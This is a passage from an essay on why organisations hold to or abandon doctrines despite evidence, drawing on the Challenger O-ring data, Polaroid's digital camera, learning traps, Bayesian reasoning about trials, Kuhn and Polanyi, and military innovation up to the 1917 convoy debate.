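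The 24 successes were also weak evidence that the Shuttle was safe. A Shuttle that fails once in 100 flights will still complete 24 in a row 79 per cent of the time, so the successes favour a perfectly safe Shuttle over that one by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. NASA disliked such reasoning. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

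The condition of the rings was much better evidence than the fact that the crews had come home. On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had damaged field joints. There were seven of these, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. But they had left out the flights without damage, and so could not see how often damage occurred at each temperature. The Commission later counted all the flights, giving the first row below. The second row makes the same comparison for the 15 flights after the pressure in the field-joint check went up to 200, since the holes in the putty might otherwise explain the difference:

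| | Damaged at 63°F or below | Damaged at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 |
| The 15 flights with the higher check pressure | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the damaged ones would be about 1 in 300 for the first row and 1 in 90 for the second. These figures make the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because the cutoff between cold and warm comes from the same data. But the managers had the data on the night of the teleconference, and the count would have taken a few minutes.

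The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley carried out a fuller analysis in 1989, using only evidence from before the accident. They used logistic regression, which in its simplest form is:

**log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × temperature**

Here *p* is the probability of damage to a ring, and the data determine *a* and *b*. A negative *b* means that damage is more likely at lower temperatures. Each flight had six first rings in its field joints, so a flight without damage adds six undamaged rings at its temperature and lowers the estimated probability of damage there. Almost all such flights were warm, so leaving them out had hidden the pattern.

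Dalal and his colleagues found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent. No Shuttle had flown within 22 degrees of 31°F, which makes the estimate for that temperature uncertain and was also a good reason not to rely on the earlier flights.

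### Normalisation of deviance and structural secrecy

According to Astronomy, social scientists at first explained the launch decision mainly as groupthink, in which members put harmony before criticism. Many others believed that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had knowingly risked the crew's lives. After years of studying the documents, Vaughan (1996) rejected this second account, which she called amoral calculation, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

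Diane Vaughan attributed the Challenger launch decision to the normalisation of deviance rather than to knowing misconduct. Engineers find something that departs from the design, look for the cause, apply a fix, and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. When the next flight comes back safely, the accepted damage becomes the standard by which they judge the next finding. Hond (2025) writes in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the fixes seemed to work because the Shuttle kept returning. Instead of breaking a standard they still recognised, people at NASA changed it through official reviews and signed waivers, so they could believe that they were following the rules.

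Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, is that senior people in a large organisation can remain ignorant of a problem without anyone deciding to deceive them, because each office knows its own part of the problem and each level passes a shorter summary to the one above. On 8 February 1985 Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis yet of the erosion and for the first time named cold as a factor. Thirteen days later, the top-level review before the next flight mentioned the erosion only once, describing it as acceptable, and did not mention temperature. John Young, the chief of the Astronaut Office, later called the joint "the secret seal". NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told the Commission he would have insisted on a new design in 1982 if he had known the seal had no reliable backup.

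Vaughan's account of drift fits 1981 to early 1985 well. Thiokol kept advising managers to accept the damage, which it would not have done if they had simply been suppressing their engineers' warnings. The account fits the last six months less well. By then Boisjoly had predicted a loss of life in writing, and Thiokol asked to close a problem that everyone involved knew was still open. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of this one. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's harsher view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials.

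The belief that the joint was safe to fly had hardened at Marshall and among Thiokol's managers. It was testable, and the managers had received engineers' evidence against it. They gave too much weight to the unbroken run of safe returns and too little to the bench tests and the ring damage. Many of NASA's most senior officials, however, had not received the evidence about cold, so the failure at their level was mainly one of reporting. In a preface to a later edition, Vaughan discusses a similar process behind the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003, and other writers have since applied her theory to AI laboratories.

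### Polaroid and the profits from film

A company can draw the same kind of false assurance from decades of profit. Polaroid dominated instant photography, and its sales grew by 23 per cent a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Davies. It sold cameras at or below cost and made its money on film, as razor companies do on blades. One manager said that in photography "all the money is in the software", meaning film, and "none of it is in the hardware".

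Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied how Polaroid responded to digital photography. The company set up a digital imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 digital work took more than 40 per cent of its research spending. Gavetti later retold the story in the Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. By 1993 the group had a working consumer digital camera with a resolution of a million pixels, which he thinks was arguably the first of its kind. The group believed Polaroid should make digital cameras even though they used no film, but senior managers would not give up the razor-and-blade model of selling cameras to make money on film. The managers won, and the group had to turn to a digital X-ray machine, which flopped.

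Polaroid did not release its first digital camera, the PDC-2000, until 1996, for roughly $3,000 to $5,000. Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000* dates the prototype to 1992 and attributes the delay to management and several other causes. By 1997 the company had lost $120 million to $130 million on digital imaging and still got more than 90 per cent of its revenue from established products. It declared bankruptcy in 2001.

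Polaroid is a weaker example of hardening than NASA. The prototype was good evidence that Polaroid could build a digital camera, but it had little bearing on the managers' doubt that the company could make money from one. The managers also did not ignore digital imaging. In May 1993 The Christian Science Monitor's *Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff* reported that the company had spent more than $100 million in five years on new products and markets, and saw its future strength in digital imaging. The managers mistakenly treated the film business as evidence about a market where customers would not need film. They could have learned more by selling a small batch of cameras in 1993, though even that would have required money and a factory.

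Polaroid might have failed even if its managers had listened to the digital group. Kodak had separate business units for digital technology from the 1980s and brought several digital products to market, but it went bankrupt too. In *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, Vinokurova (2023) examined half a century of the company's decisions and found only limited evidence of inertia.

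### How organisations learn the wrong lesson

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes how an organisation can make such mistakes without anyone being stubborn. An organisation learns which methods work while also getting better at the ones it uses. A competency trap occurs when good results with an inferior method lead it to practise that method more, so that it never gains enough experience with a better one to make it worth using. Sims's crews needed a few months' training before continuous aim produced remarkable scores, so a captain who tried it for a week could honestly have reported that the old way was better.

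Levitt and March expected the trap to be weaker when the new method is far superior or when people learn it quickly. The trap only partly explains Polaroid's case, since the company had acquired the digital skills it needed. Tripsas and Gavetti therefore put more weight on the managers' beliefs about how a photography company makes money.

An organisation that almost always succeeds is also prone to what Levitt and March call superstitious learning. Every routine it follows becomes associated with success, whether or not the routine contributed. After 24 safe returns, a NASA manager could credit the reviews, the putty or the erosion limit, but he could not tell from the returns alone which of them mattered. Levitt and March also point out that disasters are too rare to learn from directly. One remedy they mention is to study events that could have happened but did not. Boisjoly did this in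 his memo when he imagined the nozzle failure happening in a field joint.

In 1991, James March described the broader choice as one between searching for new methods (exploration) and using and improving existing ones (exploitation). Exploitation usually produces results sooner and more reliably, so organisations guided by their results tend to do too much of it. Polaroid researched digital technology extensively but hardly explored how to sell it.

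Bad luck can have a similar effect, because a method that does badly on its first trial may never get the further trials that would correct the impression. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. The paper shows that anyone who repeats what has worked will be biased against methods that are new or have variable results.

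Suppose 80 army workshops repair lorries by an old method that always yields 10 repairs a week. A new method is equally likely to yield 4 or 20 repairs in a week, so it averages 12. Each workshop tries the new method for a week and keeps it as long as its own average with that method stays above 10.

- After one week, 40 workshops have had a bad week and gone back to the old method.
- After two weeks, the other 40 are all still using the new method, since even a good week followed by a bad one averages 12.
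- After three weeks, 10 more have had one good week and two bad ones, an average of 9.3, and have given up.

By then 50 of the 80 workshops have rejected the better method, and each can support its decision with its own records. They will not find out that they were unlucky, because they have stopped collecting the evidence that would show it.

The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the new method yielded 0 or 16 repairs with equal probability, it would average 8. Half the workshops would have a good first week and overrate the method, but they would keep using it, and most would eventually see their average fall below 10. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the argument to people who use a disappointing method less often but don't drop it entirely.

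Some evidence of the effect comes from outside such models. *Hot Stove Effect*, a web page on this research, cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin (2016) of chief executives and finance officers. Those who had worked for firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. This fits the theory, but these managers may also have learned something true about debt.

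*Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020) showed that this bias affects even a rational learner who plans ahead and strikes the best balance between trying new methods and using old ones. Such a learner will come to prefer methods that start well and get worse over equally good ones that start badly and improve. An organisation can therefore hold a mistaken belief about a method it once tried without having become rigid. That belief can last a long time. For example, an air force that accepted the Wright Field umpire's conclusion and stopped developing fighters would have had no better fighters to test it with.

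Requiring more trials before a decision reduces the error. If all 80 workshops had to use the new method for five weeks before judging it, only about 15 would see an average below 10. But if the new method were the one that averages 8, every workshop would spend five weeks on an inferior method. Denrell and March found more generally that whatever protects a good method from an unlucky start also makes people persist longer with bad ones.

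## When holding to a doctrine is reasonable

If most new methods are bad, giving every one a long trial wastes resources, and leaders who turn proposals down will usually be right. Some of what looks like hardening will then be sound judgement. The defence of these leaders has four premises: most proposed innovations fail, early evidence is noisy, changing a doctrine takes considerable resources, and leaders cannot investigate everything.

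### The case for caution

Armed forces seldom know how many of their rejected proposals would have worked, because a rejected proposal rarely gets a fair trial. Software companies can test ideas far more easily. In 2009 Ron Kohavi and his colleagues at Microsoft reported that only about a third of well-run experiments there had improved the measure they were designed to improve, even though engineers had thought the ideas worth building. A new way of fighting is harder to design than a web page, so its chances may well be worse. But leaders should rely on such an average only when they know nothing else about a proposal, and Sims had given Washington direct evidence for his by sending gunnery scores from working ships.

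Early evidence is noisy because trials are small and the people running them often want a particular result. This is a good reason for leaders to discount one favourable trial of a new method, but they are less likely to remember that it applies equally to the exercises that seemed to support the old one.

The strongest reason to hold to a doctrine is that changing it is disruptive. A fleet halfway through a change may have ships following two different sets of rules. This disruption is a reason to keep using a doctrine, but it doesn't affect whether the doctrine is true. A commander who tells his staff that their method is probably wrong but that they cannot retrain before the spring is still taking the evidence seriously.

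Leaders also have limited time, so they can reasonably leave most complaints alone. Lack of time becomes a weaker excuse as the stakes rise. An admiral who can ignore a report about the design of kitbags should still find time for one about torpedoes that do not explode.

### What one good trial is worth

Suppose one proposal in ten is good, and a trial gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether the proposal is good or bad. An army that starts with 100 proposals and keeps only those that pass each trial can expect these numbers:

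| Stage | Good proposals | Bad proposals | Chance that a survivor is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After one favourable trial | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| After two | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |
| After three | 5.1 | 0.7 | 88% |

A proposal can pass a trial that is right 80 per cent of the time and still be more likely bad than good, because good proposals are rare. The trial wrongly passes a fifth of the bad proposals, and these outnumber the good ones that pass. Many people would overlook this and guess that a proposal that passes has an 80 per cent chance of being good.

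Leaders can therefore be right not to adopt a proposal after one favourable trial, because the proposal is still more likely to be bad than good. But the same figures make a second trial attractive, since another success would make the proposal more likely good than bad. Whether to run that trial depends on how valuable the information would be.

Suppose that adopting a good proposal would gain the army £10 million and adopting a bad one would lose it £10 million. After a proposal has had one success, the expected value of adopting it is 0.31 × 10 − 0.69 × 10, a loss of about £3.8 million, so the army should keep its old method. After two successes, the same calculation gives 0.64 × 10 − 0.36 × 10, a gain of £2.8 million.

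A proposal that has passed one trial has a 38 per cent chance of passing a second (10 of the 26 survivors do). If it fails, the army carries on as before and loses only the cost of the trial. The second trial is therefore worth about £1.1 million (0.38 × £2.8 million). Leaders who were right not to adopt the proposal are still wrong to refuse a second trial that costs £100,000, but they are right to refuse one that costs £2 million.

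The value of a trial also depends on its quality. If the second trial is right only 60 per cent of the time, a success raises the chance that the proposal is good from 31 to 40 per cent. The army still would not adopt the proposal, so that trial alone could not change the decision, and leaders may reasonably decline to run it even if it is free. The trials must also be independent. If the same crew repeats the trial with the same faulty instrument, a second success may add no evidence.

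How much proof leaders should demand depends on the stakes. With a gain *G* from adopting a good proposal and a loss *L* from adopting a bad one, adoption pays when the chance that the proposal is good exceeds:

***L* / (*G* + *L*)**

In the example this threshold is 50 per cent. If the army could easily reverse a mistake, so that a bad proposal lost it only £1 million, the threshold would be 9 per cent and one success would be enough. If a bad proposal would lose it £90 million, the threshold would be 90 per cent, and leaders would be right to wait for a fourth success. A navy can regear one gun and change it back, but it cannot easily undo scrapping its battleships, so an admiral should need much less evidence to regear the gun than to scrap the battleships.

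### Kuhn's defence of dogma

In the early 1960s, two writers trained as scientists argued that science works partly because scientists resist some evidence.

Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist turned historian of science, presented a paper called "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" in 1961, the year before his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In Kuhn's account, students of a mature science learn a single paradigm, meaning a governing theory together with its methods, instruments and model solutions. Researchers then spend nearly all their time on puzzles within that paradigm, and assume that each one has a solution. Without that confidence, few would put years into such narrow work. Kindi's *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition* presents this commitment as an unexpected source of science's success. The commitment can even bring about the paradigm's downfall,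 because people who know exactly what to expect are the first to notice when something else happens.

Kuhn also had a practical argument, which Schindler sets out in *Normal Science*. Every theory disagrees with some observations, so scientists who dropped a theory at the first disagreement would have no theories left. Scientists also cannot pursue every anomaly (an observation that does not fit the paradigm), because one who did would "seldom get significant work done". Kuhn compared changing a paradigm to retooling a factory, which is extravagant unless the occasion demands it.

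The history of astronomy shows how hard it can be to know when that occasion has come. Astronomers had trouble reconciling Newton's theory with the Moon's orbit for about 60 years, and some proposed changing his law of gravitation, but in 1750 it turned out that the theory could explain the orbit unchanged. If Copernicus was right that the Earth moves, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Nobody observed this until 1838, 295 years after he published. In 1859 astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was drifting in a way that Newton's theory did not predict. They looked for an unseen planet, as they had done successfully with Neptune, but there was none, and only Einstein's theory explained the drift. Waiting resolved the problem for the Moon and the stars but not for Mercury, and astronomers could not have predicted this from the anomalies alone.

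The philosopher Karl Popper thought Kuhn was describing bad scientists. In 1970 he wrote that someone trained this way was "a victim of indoctrination", and that such people would endanger science and even civilisation if they became the norm. His colleague John Watkins compared Kuhn's scientists to a religious community.

Schindler replies that Kuhn's scientists are neither uncritical nor dogmatic in the usual sense. They adopt a paradigm because it has already solved problems that its rivals could not, as Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity did in the 1740s. They keep it as long as it keeps succeeding and nobody has a better one, and they know its weaknesses and work hard to remove them. Kuhn seems to have regretted the word "dogma". He kept it out of his account of ordinary research in the book, and later forbade reprints of the paper. Schindler accepts that Kuhn's students take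 theories on the authority of teachers and textbooks, but he thinks they can judge for themselves once they know enough.

This reply makes Kuhn's argument more convincing but narrows the range of doctrines the argument can defend. A doctrine deserves this kind of loyalty if it has a record of success and no better rival. The unescorted bomber had no such record when the Air Corps committed itself to it, and the Navy's old way of aiming guns had a better rival in use at sea off China. Scientists also test a paradigm against nature in their daily work, whether they mean to or not. A peacetime army may go years without doing anything that could expose a false doctrine, and students who take the doctrine on trust may be generals before they can judge it for themselves.

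Historians have since questioned whether scientists need to share a single commitment. Nye (2016), in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*, reports that detailed studies have mostly found gradual change where Kuhn saw sudden breaks. Chemists in Lavoisier's century kept using old practices alongside new ones. In the twentieth century, Linus Pauling and Robert Mulliken built competing theories of the chemical bond from different premises, and the two theories proved complementary.

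Popper wanted scientists to attack the dominant theory, while Kuhn wanted nearly all of them to develop it. In *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, Rowbottom looks for a compromise at the level of the group, where some people can do each. An armed force can do the same by training most of its units in the doctrine and assigning one to find out where it fails. Most officers then get the benefits of a settled method, while the organisation still collects evidence against it.

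### Polanyi and the theory his colleagues rejected

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who later turned to philosophy, had more reason than Kuhn to resent scientific orthodoxy. During the First World War he developed a theory of adsorption, the process by which gases cling to solid surfaces. He proposed that a solid attracts gas molecules from some distance away, so they can pile up in a thick layer. Leading scientists objected that the electrical forces they knew of could not act this way. Most preferred the American chemist Irving Langmuir's theory that molecules stick to the surface in a layer one molecule deep. Around 1930, physicists used quantum theory to explain an attraction of the kind Polanyi needed, and other scientists eventually accepted that he had been right.

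Polanyi nevertheless agreed with his opponents on the general principle. In *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*, Polanyi (1963) called the authority of current scientific opinion "indispensable to the discipline of scientific institutions", although he thought its dangers "an unceasing menace to scientific progress". Scientists have to dismiss most claims that contradict what they think they know, usually without testing them, because most such claims are wrong and there are too many to check. Sometimes they will dismiss a correct one. Polanyi thought the principle justified despite such mistakes, even though his own theory had been wrongly dismissed.

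His opponents did fairly well by the standards used for the military cases. Although they were wrong, they had a specific objection based on the best physics available at the time, and it would have counted equally against anyone who proposed the theory.

Polanyi went further and defended scientists who claim to be certain. He argued that a claim of probability is no easier to justify than a claim of certainty, since both go beyond the evidence. This is the weakest part of his argument, because new evidence affects the two very differently. Suppose a result is a hundred times more likely if a theory is false than if it is true. By Bayes' rule, someone who was 99 per cent sure of the theory should now be about 50 per cent sure. Someone who was completely certain will remain so, and will see no point in running another experiment.

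Polanyi's argument also leaves open how much authority scientists need. They can keep an implausible theory out of the textbooks while encouraging someone to test it, just as an army can decline to adopt a proposal and still pay for a second trial. Polanyi could more easily be generous because he had other successful work and lived to see his theory accepted. A young chemist whose career depended on one rejected idea might have left science, and would then not have been invited to write about the experience.

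### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose leaders reject 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are good and 900 are bad. The leaders are right 90 per cent of the time. Historians later write about ten of the good proposals, because they make good stories, and about one of the bad ones. Someone who reads all the books will read about leaders who were wrong in 10 cases out of 11.

Sims, Chennault and Lockwood are famous partly because they turned out to be right about something important. Their stories are good evidence that organisations sometimes hold to a doctrine against evidence from their own members, and help explain how, but they cannot show how often this happens.

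Knowing the outcome also distorts people's judgement of a single case. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an unfamiliar historical conflict, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended rated that ending as more likely than those who were not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it. A historian who knows that Challenger broke up will find it hard to read a memo about O-rings as a busy manager would have read it in 1985. The best protection is to look only at the evidence people had at the time, as the statisticians did when they used data from earlier flights to estimate the danger.

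Some innovators who challenged doctrine were wrong, or only half right. Billy Mitchell, an American airman, led the bombers that sank the captured German battleship Ostfriesland in July 1921, and concluded that aircraft had made surface fleets obsolete. But the Ostfriesland was at anchor, with nobody aboard to steer, pump out water or shoot back. His crews also dropped their heaviest bombs in quick succession, although the rules called for pauses so that naval engineers could inspect the damage. The trial was strong evidence that large bombs could sink a battleship, but weak evidence that airmen could hit one that was moving and defended. Mitchell was right that such ships were vulnerable, as Japanese aircraft showed by sinking two large British warships at sea in December 1941. But navies still needed surface ships throughout the war, so scrapping a fleet in 1921 on his advice would have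 been a serious mistake.

J. F. C. Fuller, a British officer and one of the first theorists of tank warfare, predicted that tanks would do most of the fighting and infantry would have a minor role. In the Second World War, tanks that advanced without infantry and artillery were often easy targets for anti-tank guns, and successful armoured divisions combined tanks, infantry and artillery. Generals who doubted Fuller's prediction were right, even if some of them doubted it only because they were attached to cavalry.

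Fuller also did much to create the popular image of the stubborn general. He wrote that prejudice sticks to the average general's brain "like tar to a blanket". His fellow reformer Basil Liddell Hart said that the only thing harder than getting a new idea into a military mind was getting an old one out. Both men had spent years trying to persuade the British Army, so they were not neutral witnesses. The historian Williamson Murray thinks their hostility to the army's leaders eventually made them counter-productive.

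### A change adopted too readily

Organisations can also give up a doctrine too quickly. In 1956 the US Army began to reorganise its infantry and airborne divisions for atomic war. It replaced the three regiments in each division with five smaller battle groups, spread out so that one atomic bomb could not destroy too much of the division. General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's Chief of Staff, promoted the design as "Pentomic", a name that referred to the five groups and the atomic battlefield.

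A division commander now had to direct five battle groups, his artillery and other units, with no headquarters in between to share the work. Spreading out also required more radios and vehicles than the Army had, and the division was poorly suited to a long conventional war. In 1961, five years after the first conversion, the Army chose a different design.

The historian Andrew Bacevich, in *The Pentomic Era* (1986), connects the episode with the Army's struggle for a role when President Eisenhower was relying on nuclear weapons and spending much of the defence budget on them. The Air Corps was in a similar position in the 1930s, when it needed a theory to justify its independence. Both services planned for a kind of war that nobody had fought. The Army looked more innovative than the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had looked stubborn, but both acted with much more confidence than their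 evidence supported.

In *‘Fixed, Determined, Inviolable’ Military Organisational Culture and Adaptation*, Winter, an Australian Army officer, argues that military conservatism guards against radical and badly conceived change. The Pentomic division fits that description. Winter writes that the idea of armed forces as inherently opposed to change "verges on the simplistic", and he sees their caution mainly as a response to uncertainty. Nobody knows what the next war will be like, and an army that reorganises itself around the wrong prediction may lose that war.

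Winter applies this to Rommel's defeat of the British at Sidi Rezegh in Libya in 1941, which the historian Correlli Barnett blamed on twenty years of "military decadence". Winter points out that between the wars the British government assumed there would be no major war for ten years, and that the army set up experimental units to study mechanisation even though money was short. The Germans could easily imagine another war on the European continent, and under the Nazis they had the money to prepare for it. The outcome is also a poor guide here, because Sidi Rezegh was part of a larger British offensive and Rommel was in retreat within weeks.

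Winter is more persuasive about why armies in general are cautious than about whether a particular army has weighed its evidence fairly. He concedes that doctrine can become dogmatic when people apply it blindly, and thinks this may hold back innovation more than anything else. He also argues that armies adapt well once a war makes their problems clear. The Royal Air Force, for example, quickly rebuilt its ability to support ground troops in Afghanistan in 2007. But the US Navy took 21 months of war to give its submarines a working torpedo.

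### Telling caution from hardening

An outsider can seldom see how much weight leaders privately give to a finding, but can often see what they do about it:

| What to look at | Cautious leaders | Hardened leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Ask the same of results for and against the doctrine | Accept scripted successes and find fault with every failure |
| Reasons for rejecting a finding | Give a specific reason and have someone check it | Blame the finder, or offer an explanation that nobody checks |
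| Cheap trials | Allow them, or explain why no result would affect the decision | Refuse them without estimating their cost or value |
| Confidence | Admit to more doubt after a bad result, even if they keep the doctrine | Sound exactly as sure as before |

None of these signs is conclusive. Cautious people lose their tempers with difficult subordinates, and hardened ones can write polite and detailed replies.

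The most useful sign that leaders are being reasonable in holding to a doctrine is whether they will say, before a trial, what result would change their minds. The army in the worked example could announce that it will adopt any proposal that passes two independent trials. Its staff would then find it much harder to dismiss a second success as a fluke. Leaders who cannot name such a result either hold a doctrine too vague to test or have already decided to keep it.

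Leaders need not promise to give up the doctrine after one setback. In Kuhn's account, scientists changed paradigms only when anomalies had built up and somebody had a better theory, and no one could have said in advance how many anomalies it would take. Leaders can still say which failures would worry them most, or how well an alternative would have to perform. Arnold did something like this in 1933, when he asked for further tests of his own finding against fighters.

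The result that leaders say would change their minds has to be one that somebody could obtain. An air force that will reconsider its bombers only after losing a war has set a poor test. Leaders also have to act on the result if it occurs. In 1985, an O-ring came back with more damage than NASA and Thiokol had calculated was possible, but managers went on approving launches.

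## What has made organisations change a doctrine

Some leaders do give up a doctrine, and political scientists have argued since the 1980s about what makes them do it. They mostly study innovation in armed forces, meaning a major change in how a force fights. An innovation need not be a response to good evidence, and it can make an army worse, as the Pentomic divisions did in the US Army. But a theory of why armed forces change should help to explain when evidence from their own members leads them to change doctrine.

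### Pressure from outside and above

Posen argued in 1984 that armed forces avoid change because it makes their work less predictable, so civilian leaders have to force it on them, usually when a foreign threat is growing. Because civilians know too little about war to do this alone, they need a "maverick", an officer willing to side with them against his colleagues. Posen's evidence came from Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. British ministers pressed for stronger air defences, while French politicians left their army to its own defensive methods. Roosevelt's support for Sims resembles the British case.

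Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, objects that Posen does not explain what a maverick is or how civilians protect one. Changes that outsiders impose may also be short-lived. Drake and McClain (2024), in *Deviance and Innovation*, give the example of Robert Gates, who as US Secretary of Defense made the services buy mine-resistant vehicles in the late 2000s. The services later returned to their earlier priorities. They may have had good reasons, although Ukraine has since used such vehicles in a very different kind of war.

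Stephen Rosen examined 21 innovations in *Winning the Next War* (1991) and thought civilians mattered much less. He argued that senior officers develop a new "theory of victory", an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it, and then create a route to promotion for younger officers who practise the new method. Without that route, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's New Ways of War* (2014) explains, those officers would end up in a speciality that could never make them admirals. The process is slow, and by Gallo's count the US Navy took over two decades to move from battleships to carriers. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) questions Rosen's related claim that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime.

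Giving people with unwelcome evidence a route to promotion keeps them in the organisation, but it does not show whether they are right. The Air Corps also promoted officers who wrongly believed that bombers did not need fighter escorts.

Elizabeth Kier, in *Imagining War* (1997), gives more weight to an army's culture, the assumptions its officers share about how to do their job. She argues that politicians set limits, and culture shapes how officers respond to those limits. When French politicians shortened conscription, the army's leaders concluded that short-service soldiers could only defend, and chose a defensive doctrine. But Gallo, following the historian Douglas Porch, notes that this belief may have been true. Men with a year's training probably were worse at attacking. The army could have tested this by having a few battalions of them rehearse an attack and comparing them with regulars.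 Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, also disputes that doctrine caused the defeat, and blames the way the French and British carried out their doctrines.

### Change from below

In 2006 Adam Grissom reviewed this research and pointed out that nearly all of it described change from the top down. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, describes the surge of later work on changes that begin in the field. In the Spanish Civil War, for example, German gunners turned 88-millimetre anti-aircraft guns on tanks. The German army dismissed the gun for this purpose in a 1937 review, but crews used it again in the Second World War, where it became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons.

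The historian Robert Foley describes a much larger case in Defence-in-Depth's *Horizontal Military Innovation and Lessons Reports* (2015). From 1914, German units wrote reports on what they had learned in battle. In January 1916 the High Command forbade them to share any report it had not approved. That summer the battle of the Somme wore out divisions so fast that 96 of them, about three-quarters of the German army in the west, had to fight there. Divisions leaving the battle passed reports to neighbours in quieter sectors, who were eager for them because they expected to be sent in next. Together, the units worked out a defensive doctrine that often departed from their orders. A new High Command under Hindenburg and Ludendorff endorsed it in September, and in 1917 required units to write such reports after every battle and share them widely.

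Foley calls this horizontal innovation. It worked partly because the reports went straight to people whose lives would soon depend on them, without passing through the office that had written the old rules. The commanders who endorsed the change were also new, and had less reason to defend what their predecessors had written. But the doctrine may have been less new than Foley suggests. Tony Cowan, another historian, notes that German rules of October 1915 already called for at least two positions, far enough apart that the enemy would have to attack each separately.

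When every report is shared, the important ones can get lost. Hunzeker and Harkness write in *Detecting the Need for Change* that British headquarters in France was handling 195,000 telegrams a month by the end of the First World War. They add that soldiers at the front know an attack has failed but often cannot tell why. They recommend a staff of specialists and front-line soldiers who filter the reports, have some protection when they disagree, and answer directly to senior commanders. They credit such staffs with helping the British army to recognise faults in its assault tactics from 1917, though much else in the army was changing at the same time.

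Improvisation can delay wider change. Griffin cites research on the British army in Afghanistan which suggests that when small units solve their own problems well, the army as a whole sees less need to learn. *The Military as a Learning Organisation* calls this an "adaptation trap". Armies set up lessons-learned systems in both world wars and dropped them when the campaigns ended. NATO members have built permanent ones since the early 2000s, with mixed results. Sceptics think these systems only gather information or reinforce existing routines, while supporters point to the Israeli army, which has turned lessons from the field into new training and doctrine.

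### Seven doctrines in two services

Gallo, a US Army officer, compared seven doctrines that the Army and the Marine Corps adopted between 1945 and 2001. He concluded that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient for change. Civilians played little part in most of the cases. In the clearest case where they did intervene, President Kennedy tried and failed to make the Army prepare for counterinsurgency, which means fighting guerrillas and winning over the population. The Army changed some manuals but left most of its methods alone because its leaders thought a major war with the Soviet Union was the greater danger.

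Gallo found that the services often changed their doctrine when they feared for their future. After the first atomic bombs, Marine leaders worried that one bomb could destroy a landing fleet, and that politicians would no longer see a use for the Corps. They developed a doctrine for landing troops by helicopter instead. Gallo doubts that the new doctrine would have made the Marines any safer from nuclear attack, so their willingness to change doesn't show that they weighed the evidence well.

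Gallo's finding that intervention is unnecessary needs some qualification, because he also found that services change early to prevent civilians from interfering. Civilians then influence the result without giving an order, because officers know they could give one. Changes made this way may affect only vocabulary. In the 1990s the Army announced that it was ready for "Full-Spectrum Operations", including peacekeeping and guerrilla war, but Gallo judges the changes superficial. Drake and McClain find that Marines have used the language of their 1989 manual *Warfighting* for over thirty years without fully adopting its methods.

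### The convoy decision of 1917

Britain's adoption of convoy in the First World War is a useful test of these theories because politicians, admirals and a relatively junior officer all took part. In a convoy, ships sail together under the protection of warships. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, already protected troopships this way, but in January 1917 it advised against convoys for merchant ships, arguing that a larger group gave a submarine a better chance of success. On 1 February, German submarines began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning.

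The Admiralty had other objections to convoys. Merchant crews might not be able to keep formation at night, fast ships would have to wait for slow ones, and ships arriving together would clog the ports. Merchant captains it consulted in February said they would rather sail alone. Above all, the Navy seemed to have far too few destroyers to escort every ship.

That last objection depended on a misleading count. The Admiralty published figures showing about 2,500 arrivals at British ports each week and as many departures. It had included small coastal vessels and short crossings, and had counted the same ship again at every call. Commander Reginald Henderson, of the Admiralty's anti-submarine division, obtained better figures from the Ministry of Shipping, which showed that only about 120 to 140 ocean-going ships arrived each week and a similar number left.

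The published count had also made the losses look bearable. If submarines sank 20 ocean-going ships in a week, that was 0.4 per cent of all 5,000 arrivals and departures, but nearly 8 per cent of the roughly 260 by ocean-going ships. The Admiralty had produced the count for the public, partly to reassure neutral shipowners, so somebody there presumably knew what it included, but nobody seems to have asked whether it was the right number for planning escorts.

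Henderson also had evidence from escorted sailings. Since February he had helped to organise them for ships carrying coal to France, and submarines had sunk well under 1 per cent of those ships.

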